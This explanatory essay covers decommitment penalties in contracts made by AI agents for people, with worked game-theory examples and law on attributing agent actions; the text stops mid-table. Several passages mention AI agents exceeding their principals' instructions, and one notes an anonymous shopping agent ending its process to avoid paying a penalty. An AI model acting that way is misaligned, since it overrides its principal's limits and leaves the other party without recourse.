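# Decommitment penalties for AI agents that make contracts for people

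## Paying to leave a deal, and who owes the payment when an AI agent made it

A decommitment penalty is a sum, set when a contract is signed, that either party can pay the other to get out of the deal. Legal scholars have long studied what someone who breaks a contract should pay. In the 1990s computer scientists took up the question because they wanted rules for programs that bargain with one another on behalf of separate owners. AI agents, programs that carry out a person's instructions with little supervision, have since begun to shop, book and haggle for the public, so someone has to decide how much backing out should cost.

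Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a van and two movers for a house move on a Saturday, and the agent agrees a price of $600 with a removal firm. The contract lets either side leave by paying the other $80. Two days later a second firm offers to do the job for $450. This is her outside offer, the best alternative deal that a party finds after signing. The agent can keep the contract and pay $600. It can pay the $80 and hire the second firm, which brings the total to $530 and saves $70. Or it can ask the first firm for a lower price. If the job costs the first firm $400, the firm expects a profit of $200. If it also has no other customer for that Saturday, a cancellation would leave it with only the $80. Both sides would then be better off with any new price between $480 and $530 than with a cancellation.

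With a penalty of $200, the second firm's offer would be useless, since leaving would bring her bill to $650. If the penalty is high enough, no offer can justify leaving, and the booking is in effect a full commitment contract, which neither side can leave whatever happens later. If the penalty is zero, the booking binds nobody. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, named the contracts in this range leveled commitment contracts. Each has a price and a decommitment penalty for each side, and the penalties determine how binding it is.

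Breach ordinarily means failing to do what a contract requires. Someone who pays an agreed sum to leave arguably hasn't breached the contract, but the literature uses the word for both cases. Economists call a breach efficient if it leaves the parties better off in total than performance would have. The $80 penalty doesn't change that total, because one party loses what the other gains. In the house move, switching firms saves the woman $150 before the penalty and costs the first firm its $200 profit, so together they are $50 worse off. If the firm could fill the Saturday with another job worth $160 in profit, it would lose only $40, and together they would be $110 better off. Her agent calculates the same $70 saving in both cases. An exit price that ignores the other side's loss can therefore allow breaches that leave the parties worse off in total, unless they renegotiate first.

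### Why a price and not a list of reasons

The familiar way to deal with an uncertain future is a contingency contract, which makes the parties' obligations depend on future events. For example, a firm may cancel if its van breaks down, or a customer may cancel if the sale of her flat falls through. These contracts can raise the expected gains of both sides, and they make some deals possible that nobody would sign under full commitment. Sandholm and Lesser accept these benefits but still think contingency contracts are a poor tool for automated bargaining. People do not know every event that might matter, and programming the ones they do know into an agent takes a lot of work and is prone to error. Events also matter in combination. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and each might need its own terms.

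The removal firm could also lie, because only it knows whether its van has really broken down. If a breakdown lets it cancel for free, the firm has a good reason to report one when it finds a better-paid job for the same day. To check the report, the parties would need an affordable method that neither could manipulate.

An exit price avoids these troubles because the firm pays its $80 and gives no reason. Each side decides based on its own circumstances, and nobody has to verify anything except the payment. Sandholm and Lesser also point out that an exit price reduces computation for software agents. An agent can bid using a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins, since it can still leave the deal if the careful figures look bad.

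The drawback of a decommitment penalty is that a firm whose van has broken down pays as much as one that leaves for a better offer. When a few events matter most and both sides can observe them, such as snow closing an airport, a contingency clause is easy to write and less harsh on the unlucky party. A contract can include both a penalty and a contingency clause.

An exit price also differs from an option, which the buyer pays for whether or not she uses it. Suppose the removal firm sold a right to cancel for $20, payable at booking. A customer who cancels one time in four would pay the same on average under this option as under the $80 penalty. The two work differently once the cheaper offer turns up, though. The option's holder has already spent her $20, so she gains by switching to any firm that is a dollar cheaper. Under the penalty she switches only for a saving of more than $80. (Whether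 a court would enforce the $80 is a separate matter, since many legal systems refuse to enforce excessive sums and some let consumers withdraw from certain purchases for nothing.)

### Waiting for the other side to leave

So far the woman's agent has assumed that the removal firm will stay in the deal. But the firm may also be looking for a better job, and if it leaves first, it pays her $80. She would then hire the second firm for $450, for a net cost of $370, compared with $530 if her agent leaves first. Suppose the agent must decide now whether to leave or stay, and the cheaper offer will remain open. Staying costs her $600 if the firm performs and $370 if it leaves, so staying has the lower expected cost when the chance of the firm leaving is above about 30 per cent.

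This is strategic breach, in which a party deciding whether to leave also considers what the other side is likely to do. It usually stays in the hope that the other side will leave first and pay. The firm can reason the same way. Sandholm and Lesser warn that the two may then keep a contract that each would have done better to leave, even after paying the penalty.

Freedom to react to news can't make one person deciding alone worse off, but Sandholm and Lesser use the prisoner's dilemma to show that it can hurt two people. Two players in separate rooms each press a button marked "cooperate" or "defect". If both cooperate, they get 3 each; if both defect, they get 1 each; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and their payoffs add up to 2. If the buttons have no labels, the players press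 at random and their expected total is 4.5, so they do worse when they know which button is which. The value of an exit clause therefore has to be proved. Sandholm and Lesser prove that, in their model, both parties can expect to gain from exit penalties despite strategic breach.

Sandholm and Lesser write that agents may decommit "insincerely", meaning the reluctance just described, where a party stays in a deal although leaving looks profitable. In what follows, insincere commitment means nearly the opposite, which is entering a deal one expects to leave because holding it for a while is worth more than the penalty. The woman's agent would do this if it booked three removal firms for the same Saturday, at a penalty of $20 each, and planned to drop two. Sandholm and Lesser list a milder version among the advantages of their scheme. An agent can make low-commitment offers to several parties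 at once and back out of all but one, which is faster than asking them in turn. The rejected firms' view of this depends on whether $20 covers the cost of an unused van.

### Whom the deal binds

The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is its principal. Unlike a human agent, an AI agent is not a legal person, has no money of its own and cannot be sued. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, according to which software cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability under American law, so responsibility must fall on a user, a developer, a platform or another legally recognised party.

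The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has for some time governed how electronic agents form contracts in the United States. It is a model statute that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under section 14, given in its Massachusetts version in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent and a human being can form one too. The woman therefore cannot escape the removal contract by saying she never read it. The Act does let an individual undo her own slip, such as a mistyped quantity, if she was dealing with someone else's electronic agent and it gave her no chance to correct the error. Mistakes by her own agent fall outside that exception and under the ordinary law of mistake.

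The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a state enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. The Model Law goes further than section 14 in setting out who an automated system's actions are attributed to. Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, actions are attributed by whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not defeat attribution. The guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality".

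The Model Law covers the performance of contracts, including termination, as well as their formation, so when an agent cancels a booking, its principal has cancelled it. Under Article 10, a party cannot excuse a failure to perform solely on the ground that it used an automated system. It is still unclear how widely these rules will apply. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to build the Model Law into EU policy.

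### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Attribution settles whose act it was but not who finally bears the loss, and UNCITRAL's guide deliberately treats these as separate questions. The Model Law offers states one optional safeguard, Article 8. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it. Suppose the woman's agent had accepted a $5,000 penalty on a $600 move. The removal firm could hardly believe she had expected that, and both conditions for blocking the penalty would probably be met. If she had told her agent to accept no penalty above $80 and it agreed to $120, Article 8 would do little for her, because the firm had no way of knowing her limit.

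If the assistant were human, the law of agency would apply here. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's actual authority covers what the principal spelled out and what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent who exceeds this authority is liable for the excess. In the paper's example, an agent who overspends by $50 pays the $50. The principal may still be bound to the other party. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* calls it apparent authority and gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she can sign for the bar.

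These doctrines fit software badly. American agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, so the user has no legal agent from whom to recover the extra $40. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that principals who want to escape a deal usually argue either that the agency never existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. Even if a software user won the first argument, attribution rules would still bind her to the contract. The second argument is hard to make against a seller who saw a valid payment but not the instructions behind it.

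Responsibility is even harder to assign when the agent stays within its spending limit but buys the wrong thing. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered. The nonrefundable fare is in effect an exit penalty equal to the whole price, which the family's agent agreed to. Wagman lists the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the ranking platform and the payment company as parties that might bear the loss, and finds no rule for choosing among them.

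Opinions differ on what the rule should be. A New York enforcement attorney argued at a conference that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). UNCITRAL's text does not affect any claim the user may have against a provider, but this helps her only if local law gives her one. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the American arbitration body AAA-ICDR, presents a paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman. They expect courts to fall back on doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results.

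The principal ordinarily pays the penalty, and it influences the agent only if someone built or told the agent to count it. If the second firm had asked $550, an agent told only to "find the cheapest van" might have switched to save $50 on the rental, leaving its principal $80 worse off after the penalty. An agent with orders never to pay a cancellation fee would have turned down the $70 saving in the original example. A human agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the principal's best interests, and may have to pay for mistakes personally. Software has no such personal stake, so the penalty can affect its choices only through the people who design and instruct it.

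### What agents buy in late 2026

Agents still place a tiny share of consumer orders, about one in 6,150 on Black Friday 2026 according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). But the number is growing fast. Across its network of merchants, the fraud-prevention company Forter counted 197 times as many agent-placed orders in the last days of November as in the 2025 peak season (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026). Meta's agent Muse, which appeared only in September, placed 53% of agent-placed orders in the week to November 29. The average agent-placed order that season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Over the three months to the end of November, travel orders averaged $509, physical goods $249, digital goods $132 and food deliveries $119. Businesses have used automated contracting for longer, in supply chains, advertising and currency trading, though UNCITRAL's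 guide describes most of it as routine and low-risk or as taking place under rules agreed beforehand.

The agents also make mistakes. Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. At that rate, people may want to leave a deal more often because the agent bought the wrong thing than because they found a better offer. Some sellers would rather not deal with outside agents, and Amazon blocks them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

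Products differ in how much an agent may do alone. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment tool for agents, available at first to US subscribers to its Pro plan. The tool requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total before approving with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI told Steele it expects users to delegate more over time.

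## Game theory of two parties who can each pay to leave

In the house move, the woman's agent and the removal firm each had to guess whether the other would cancel first. Sandholm and Lesser built a model that works out both decisions together. They had already argued in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996) that exit penalties can make deals possible that no binding contract could, even if the parties use the penalties manipulatively. The 2001 paper gives the full analysis.

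### The model

A buyer wants a job done and a seller can do it. Under their contract, the buyer pays the price ρ (rho) if the job goes ahead. The buyer owes the seller a penalty a if the buyer leaves, and the seller owes the buyer a penalty b if the seller leaves.

After signing, each side looks for other offers. The buyer's outside offer, x, is the lowest price anyone else would charge for the same job. The seller's outside offer, y, is the most anyone else would pay it for the same job. If one side gets no offer, its x or y stands for whatever it falls back on.

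Each party sees only its own offer, but before signing, both know how likely each value of x and y is. Knowing one offer would not help predict the other. Each party wants only one contract. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money they end up with, so a certain 50 is worth as much to them as an even chance of 0 or 100.

| What happens | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
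|---|---|---|
| Both stay | −ρ | ρ |
| Only the buyer leaves | −x − a | y + a |
| Only the seller leaves | −x + b | y − b |

The model leaves out the job's value to the buyer because the job gets done in every row, by this seller or by someone else. It also leaves out the seller's effort, which is the same for either customer.

The price and the penalties cancel out of the joint payoff, like the $80 in the house move. If the contract goes ahead, the two payoffs add up to zero. If either side leaves, they add up to y − x, whatever the penalty was. So the pair does best by parting whenever y is larger than x and keeping the contract otherwise, but neither party can follow that rule because neither knows both numbers.

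### Why the seller holds on

Suppose the seller has to announce its decision first. If the seller leaves, the buyer is free and collects b, so it gains nothing by paying to leave too. If the seller stays, the buyer knows this when it decides, and it leaves if x + a < ρ, or equivalently x < ρ − a. This happens with probability p.

The seller knows p but not x. If it leaves, it gets y − b. If it stays, it gets y + a when the buyer goes on to leave and ρ when the buyer stays. So the seller leaves when

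y − b > p(y + a) + (1 − p)ρ

Collecting the terms in y and dividing by 1 − p gives

y > ρ + (b + p·a)/(1 − p)

The seller should leave only if y exceeds ρ + b + p(a + b)/(1 − p). A seller who ignored the buyer would leave out the last term, which accounts for the probability p that the buyer was about to leave anyway. In that case, a seller who leaves first pays b unnecessarily and misses the chance to collect a. Leaving improves the seller's position only if the buyer would have stayed, which has probability 1 − p, so the gain in that case has to make up for the loss in the other. The minimum offer that justifies leaving therefore rises with p.

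### The paper's example

Sandholm and Lesser take x to be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and y anywhere from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the seller expects to receive 55. The seller would therefore accept a full commitment contract only at a price of at least 55, and the buyer only at a price of at most 50, so no price suits both.

Now let the price be 52.5, the buyer's penalty 30 and the seller's penalty 20. The buyer leaves if x is below 22.5, which happens with probability p = 0.225. The seller's threshold for leaving is 52.5 + (20 + 0.225 × 30)/0.775, or about 87.0. It would be 72.5 if the seller ignored the chance that the buyer leaves. The buyer's expected payoff is about −45.8, against −50 without a contract, and the seller's is about 61.7, against 55. Both gain from this contract, although neither would accept a binding one at the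 same price.

The joint payoffs below come from applying the paper's formulas to its example and do not appear in the paper. The same is true of the variations on the example later in this discussion, unless the text credits them to a source.

| Arrangement | Joint payoff (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| Full commitment at any price | 0 |
| No contract | 5 |
| Price 52.5, penalties 30 and 20 | 15.9 |
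| Same contract, if each side left whenever its own offer beat it after the penalty | 17.8 |
| Best penalties (for instance price 46, buyer's penalty 12.67, seller's penalty 9.56) | 18.5 |
| Perfect information: the parties part exactly when y is above x | 20.2 |

The seller's waiting costs the pair 1.9 on average, the difference between 17.8 and 15.9, but the loss in a single case can be much larger. Suppose the seller finds an offer of 80 and the buyer finds one of 30. Neither offer is good enough to make either party leave, so the contract goes ahead at 52.5. Had the seller left, it would have kept 60 after paying the penalty, and the buyer would have paid a net 10. Both would have been better off, by a total of 50. Sandholm and Lesser point out that the loss has no upper limit in general, because a high enough penalty can make a party arbitrarily reluctant to leave.

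Penalties this size also fail to stop some harmful exits. If the seller finds an offer of 90 and the buyer's best alternative costs 95, the seller leaves and gains 17.5 after paying the penalty of 20. The buyer then pays 95, less the 20 it collects, and is 22.5 worse off than under the contract.

In this example, a contract at a price of 50 that either side could leave without penalty would have a joint payoff of 16.4, slightly more than the paper's contract. Free exit can't leave either side worse off here than having no contract, because the deal survives only if both prefer it to their outside offers. But it does allow selfish exits, such as a buyer leaving to save 5 even if the seller then loses 40. Well-chosen penalties prevent many of these exits and raise the joint payoff to 18.5, though badly chosen ones do less good than no penalty.

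### When exit penalties help both sides

The example proves one of the paper's theorems, that a leveled commitment contract can suit both parties when no full commitment contract does. The result holds for a range of penalties. Sandholm and Lesser calculate that at a price of 52.5, if the seller's penalty is so high that the seller never leaves, any buyer's penalty between 2.5 and about 30.1 benefits both parties. If only the seller can realistically leave, any seller's penalty between 2.5 and about 34.0 does. A smaller penalty doesn't compensate the party left behind, and a larger one makes the right to leave worth too little to the party that has it.

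Another theorem covers parties who could have signed a full commitment contract. Suppose the seller's outside offers have an upper limit, and there is some chance that the buyer's outside offer will be lower than the seller's average one. Then for any full commitment contract, some contract with penalties gives both sides a higher expected payoff. The same is true if the buyer's outside offers have a lower limit and there is some chance that the seller's offer will exceed the buyer's average one.

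The proof constructs the better contract by modifying a binding one. In the example, the price rises from 60 to 65, the buyer's penalty is 10, and the seller's penalty is so high that the seller never leaves. The buyer now leaves whenever x is below 55. The seller then gets its outside offer, 55 on average, plus the 10 penalty. The seller therefore averages 65 whether or not the buyer leaves, 5 more than before. The buyer leaves 55 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 37.5 including the penalty, and pays 65 otherwise, so its average cost falls from 60 to 49.9. The buyer's savings from good outside offers more than cover the seller's extra 5.

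The condition is weak. It fails if, for example, the buyer's alternatives all cost 80 or more and the seller's all pay 40 or less. Parting could then never help, so a binding contract is the best the two can do. Sandholm and Lesser conclude that the best leveled commitment contract is never worse than the best full commitment contract, as long as outside offers have limits, because very high penalties make a contract binding in effect. This result does not extend to carelessly chosen penalties.

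All this assumes that the seller still has another offer to take when the buyer leaves. Sandholm and Lesser also consider a seller who must refuse a firm offer in order to sign. By the time the buyer decides whether to leave, that offer is gone and the seller has only a poorer fallback, like a removal firm that turned away another customer for the same Saturday and cannot refill the slot. If the fallback is no higher than the average price the buyer pays elsewhere when it leaves, each departure costs the seller, on average, at least as much as it saves the buyer. No penalty can turn that into a joint gain, so exit penalties achieve nothing that a binding contract cannot. Sandholm and Lesser consider this case fairly narrow because it needs a very low fallback, but that is ordinary for services tied to a date, such as moving vans and hotel rooms.

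### Deciding at the same time

The parties could also decide simultaneously, rather than the seller going first. In this model, that means neither knows the other's decision when it makes its own, even if they decide at different times. The contract must then specify whether both pay or neither does if both leave.

If both parties must pay when both leave, a seller who leaves always owes its penalty, b. It collects the buyer's penalty, a, whenever the buyer leaves, whether or not it leaves too, so a does not enter its comparison of leaving and staying. Leaving earns the seller y − ρ more only if the buyer would have stayed, so it leaves when (1 − p)(y − ρ) > b, where p is the probability that the buyer leaves. If neither party pays when both leave, the seller owes b only when the buyer stays, but by leaving it gives up the a it would have collected when the buyer leaves. It therefore leaves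 when (1 − p)(y − ρ) > (1 − p)b + p·a. The buyer reasons in the same way about q, the probability that the seller leaves.

| Version | Buyer leaves if x is below | Seller leaves if y is above | Thresholds for ρ = 52.5, a = 26.25, b = 30 | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller decides first | ρ − a | ρ + (b + p·a)/(1 − p) | 26.25 and 102.52 | 13.2 |
| Simultaneous, both pay | ρ − a/(1 − q) | ρ + b/(1 − p) | 20.50 and 90.24 | 14.9 |
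| Simultaneous, neither pays | ρ − a − q·b/(1 − q) | ρ + b + p·a/(1 − p) | 19.03 and 88.67 | 14.9 |

The thresholds for the simultaneous version come from the paper. They are harder to find than those in the seller-first version because each side's threshold depends on the other's. The seller's threshold depends on p, which depends on the buyer's threshold, which depends on q, which depends on the seller's threshold. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of thresholds at which each side does the best it can given what the other does. The theorems above hold in all three versions.

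For any p, the seller is most reluctant when it must decide first. Sandholm and Lesser also say the seller is less reluctant when neither party pays than when both do. This follows from their payoffs only if the seller's penalty is larger than the buyer's, as it is in the table. With penalties of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller, the order reverses, with the seller's threshold at 74.3 if both pay and 77.4 if neither does.

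One party's reluctance to leave disappears when the seller's penalty is very high or close to zero. If the penalty is so high that the seller never leaves, the buyer has no reason to wait and simply compares its outside offer with the contract. As the penalty approaches zero, the effect depends on the rule for when both parties leave. If both must pay, the seller stops waiting because leaving costs it almost nothing. If neither pays, the buyer stops waiting because it would receive almost nothing if the seller left.

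### Finding the best penalties

A program can find good contracts by working backwards. The joint payoff depends only on when the parties separate, and so only on the two thresholds. Call the buyer's threshold s and the seller's t. In the example, with the seller deciding first, the joint payoff is

(550 + 50t − t²/2)/110 + t·s(t − s)/22,000

The first term covers cases where the seller leaves, and the second covers cases where the seller stays and the buyer leaves. For any t, the best s is half of t. Substituting this and solving for t gives 66.7, so s is 33.3 and the joint payoff is 18.5. At a price of 46, the buyer's penalty must be 12.67 and the seller's 9.56 for self-interested parties to use these thresholds.

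If the seller ignored the buyer's likely moves, its penalty would have to be 20.67 to produce the same threshold. Its reluctance to leave while it waits for the buyer to act therefore provides more than half of what keeps it in the contract. The pair loses nothing from this reluctance once the penalties allow for it. The remaining gap, from 18.5 to 20.2, exists because neither side knows the other's offer, and no choice of penalties can change that.

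The best penalties also match, on average, what contract lawyers call expectation damages: they leave the other party as well off as if the contract had been kept. When the buyer leaves, the seller's outside offer averages 33.3, because the seller would already have left if the offer were above 66.7. Adding the buyer's penalty of 12.67 brings this to 46, exactly the contract price. The seller's penalty likewise compensates the buyer in full on average.

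*Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) gives general methods for such calculations. One set of algorithms finds the thresholds and the probabilities of leaving for a given price and penalties, and another searches for the best price and penalties. The paper also covers when a solution exists and when there is only one, and extends the algorithms to contracts among more than two parties. *eMediator* (Sandholm, 1999) describes a free web service built on this work. Users typed in or drew the likely distribution of each side's outside offers. The program then found the best contract for each version of the rules, accounting for strategic waiting, and divided the gain equally or in another proportion. According to Sandholm and Lesser, Mitsubishi also applied leveled commitment contracts to an electronic market for recycling construction waste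 in Japan.

### Why the rules of exit matter less than they seem to

The three versions give different results for the same contract. However, Sandholm and Zhou (1999) proved in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* that all three lead to the same joint payoff if the parties choose the best price and penalties for each version separately.

In the example, a price and two penalties determine two thresholds in each version, and each version can reach the best pair, 33.3 and 66.7. At a price of 50, the following contracts produce those thresholds.

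| Version | Buyer's penalty | Seller's penalty | Buyer's gain over no contract | Seller's gain over no contract | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller decides first | 16.67 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 7.91 | 18.5 |
| Simultaneous, both pay | 10.10 | 11.11 | 7.74 | 5.72 | 18.5 |
| Simultaneous, neither pays | 8.64 | 12.35 | 8.23 | 5.24 | 18.5 |

The gains differ between rows, but the parties can correct that by adjusting the price. Sandholm and Zhou also proved that the parties can divide the surplus in any way that leaves both better off without reducing it. The parties choose three numbers, the price and the two penalties, but have only two thresholds to meet, so they can negotiate over the remaining number. When the seller decides first, a price of 42.1 gives the whole gain of 13.5 to the buyer, 55.6 gives it all to the seller, and 48.8 splits it equally. Each unit added to the price must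 also be added to the buyer's penalty and subtracted from the seller's. Sandholm and Lesser warn that if the parties fix the penalties first and then bargain over the price, some divisions will shrink the total.

*Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (An and Lesser, 2011) models a buyer and seller who take turns proposing a price and a single penalty that applies to both. If both reason perfectly, they agree immediately, but a selfish party may prefer a contract that does not maximise the joint payoff. In the example where the seller decides first, only one contract with a common penalty reaches a joint payoff of 18.5. It has a price of 44.4 and a penalty of 11.1, and the buyer gains 11.1 while the seller gains 2.4. The seller would much prefer a price of 52 and a penalty of 12, which lowers the joint payoff to 18.1 but raises the seller's gain to 5.5. Separate penalties would remove the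 conflict, since a higher price could then give the seller more without changing the thresholds. An and Lesser expect that computing the best penalty may be intractable with many agents, who know less about one another.

The tie between the three versions depends on risk neutrality. When both parties receive offers good enough to leave for, which happens about 13 per cent of the time under the contracts in the table, two penalties change hands if both must pay, one if the seller decides first, and none if neither pays. Risk-neutral parties care only about how much they pay and receive on average, so the price can make up for any difference. A party that dislikes risk also cares about when the payments fall. Losing 20 in a bad year hurts it more than gaining 20 in a good year helps, so two contracts with the same thresholds and the same average payments are no longer equally good. Sandholm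 and Lesser note that the ranking of the versions then depends on each party's attitude to risk, and that the price and penalties can shift risk to whichever side minds it less, in return for a higher average payoff.

### Why the authors prefer one side to go first

Because the joint payoff is tied, Sandholm and Lesser compare the versions on other grounds. The simultaneous version where neither pays involves the fewest payments, but they lean towards having the parties decide in sequence, mainly because it is easier to predict what rational parties will do.

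When the seller decides first, the buyer doesn't have to guess what the seller will do, and the seller can work out the buyer's choice in advance and reason back from it to its own. This sequential game always has exactly one solution. In a simultaneous game, each side's best decision depends on a belief about the other's, and that belief has to match what the other side actually does. Several pairs of thresholds may meet this condition, and the parties would have no way to know which pair to expect. The first mover in the sequential game need not lose by going first, because the parties can set the price to allow for the second mover's apparent advantage.

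In practice both sides may try to answer last, because whoever answers second can see that the other has left, say that it wishes to stay, and collect the penalty. When no trusted third party can collect the decisions, Sandholm and Lesser suggest using encryption to make them simultaneous. Each side encrypts its decision and sends it to the other, and they exchange keys once both have received the encrypted messages. Neither side can then read the other's decision before fixing its own, or change its own afterwards.

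### When the parties have the wrong beliefs

The seller's threshold depends on p, which it has to estimate. Suppose that in the main example, with penalties of 30 and 20, the seller believes the buyer will leave 40 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 22.5 per cent. The seller's threshold rises from 87.0 to 105.8, so it almost never leaves. The mistake costs the seller about 1.2 on average. It costs the buyer about 3.4, most of what the buyer stood to gain, because when the seller leaves, the buyer collects 20 and pays only 50 on average elsewhere.

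Sandholm and Lesser conclude that when both parties' futures are uncertain, a party with perfectly accurate beliefs can still be harmed by the other's errors. To judge a contract, it must consider the other side's beliefs as well as the facts, which is hard for an agent dealing with strangers.

The problem goes away if only one side's future is uncertain. A seller with a known outside offer that stays open will never want to pay to leave a contract it was willing to sign, because it has learned nothing new since signing. The buyer can therefore ignore what the seller believes and leave when x is below ρ − a. Each side's expected payoff depends on the facts and the terms of the contract. A mistaken seller may still sign a bad deal but cannot harm a well-informed buyer.

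Mistaken beliefs can also create a deal that should not exist. In one of the paper's examples, the seller must turn down a firm offer of 55 to sign the contract, and gets nothing elsewhere if the buyer then leaves. The buyer knows that its outside offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, but the seller believes the range is 50 to 150. The proposed contract sets a price of 60 and a penalty of 10 if the buyer leaves. The buyer would leave for any offer below 50, which the seller thinks can never happen, so the seller expects a certain 60. The buyer expects to pay 47.5 on average with the contract and 50 without it, so both sign. The buyer actually leaves half the time, and the seller gets 35 on average instead of the 55 it turned down.

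No contract of either kind could have benefited both parties in this situation. The mistaken seller bears the whole loss, and the paper proves that this always happens when only one party is mistaken. If the buyer is also mistaken, both can lose. Suppose the buyer's outside offers actually range only from 0 to 60. Waiting would have cost the buyer 30 on average, while the contract costs it 39.2, and the seller averages 18.3. The exit clause makes this kind of error easier, because the buyer would have refused to sign at a binding price of 60.

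### What the model assumes

The results assume that each side knows the distribution of the other's offers, because calculating the best penalties requires both distributions. A firm that has rented out thousands of vans may have a good estimate of how often customers find something cheaper, but a customer who moves house twice in a decade has little idea how often the firm finds a better job.

The size of the gains depends even more on the assumption that the offers are independent. Prices in a market tend to move together, so in a busy month the buyer's alternatives are expensive and the seller's are lucrative. In an extreme case, the seller's offer is always exactly 10 per cent above the buyer's. Each offer on its own still has the same range and average as in the example. But y is now always at least as large as x, so the pair always does best by parting, and their highest joint payoff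 is 5, the same as with no contract. The whole benefit in the example comes from cases in which one side's luck differs from the other's.

The model also assumes that a party that leaves pays its penalty. If the seller could leave without paying its penalty of 20, its threshold would drop from 87.0 to 61.2, and the buyer's expected gain would fall from 4.2 to almost nothing. Sandholm raised this problem in the 1990s, observing that an anonymous shopping agent could end its own process and leave the other party with nobody to sue.

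The joint payoff counts only the two parties to the contract. If the woman's removal firm cancels, the family waiting to move into her old flat may have to pay for a hotel, and that loss appears in neither party's payoff. The payoffs also leave out anything the outside customer who hires the firm may gain. A contract that is best for the two parties may therefore be too easy or too hard to leave when everyone else's gains and losses are counted.

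The model also simplifies what happens between signing and leaving. Neither side spends money preparing for the job, so leaving wastes only the contract itself. Neither can provoke the other into leaving in order to collect the penalty. They also don't renegotiate, though in the case where the contract went ahead despite offers of 80 and 30, honest renegotiation would have been worth 50 to them. Each party makes one decision about one contract, and the penalties stay the same over time. For markets with many contracts, Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise over time, partly to stop agents from endlessly leaving and re-signing the same deals.

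## How large the penalty should be: economic theory and contract law

Economists who study contract law start from the simple rule that a party who leaves a contract should pay what the other side loses. Most of their work has been on what the two-party model leaves out, especially preparation costs, renegotiation and people outside the contract.

In the house move, a cancellation costs the firm $40 if it can refill the Saturday and $200 if it can't. If the penalty equals that loss, the woman's agent cancels only when she saves more than the firm loses. If the loss is $40, a penalty of $200 would stop her from taking the $150 saving, and the two would miss a joint gain of $110. If the loss is $200, a penalty of $40 would let her take the saving and leave the two $50 worse off overall.

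A penalty fixed at signing doesn't change with the firm's actual loss. If the firm refills a cancelled Saturday three times in four, its average loss is $80, the figure in the contract. But the loss from a particular cancellation can be higher or lower, so her agent will sometimes make the wrong choice about whether to cancel. A fixed penalty does give the firm a reason to look for another customer, because it keeps the $80 even if it finds one. If she had to pay the firm's actual loss instead, the firm could leave the day empty and charge her for it, unless a court reduced the award.

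### Full compensation, wasted spending, or nothing

Courts in most countries award expectation damages, which fully compensate the victim of a breach. Shavell (1980), in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, argued that such damages can substitute for terms the parties left out of their contract. His later textbook chapters, *Economic Analysis of Contract Law* (Shavell, 2003), give an example. A seller agrees to build a machine worth 100 to a buyer, who will pay on delivery and must first spend 5 on preparations. The machine has a 30 per cent chance of costing 20 to build, a 50 per cent chance of costing 60, and a 20 per cent chance of costing 200. If the two could write a complete contract, it would require the seller to build the machine if the cost was 20 or 60, but not if it was 200.

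The table applies four damage rules to this case at a price of 50. Reliance damages repay only what the victim spent expecting the deal to go ahead. The joint gains follow from Shavell's figures.

| Rule | Seller pays on leaving | Seller builds if the cost is below | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damages | 0 | 50 | 19 |
| Reliance damages | 5 | 55 | 19 |
| Expectation damages | 50 | 100 | 39 |
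| Very high penalty | 175 | 225 | 19 |

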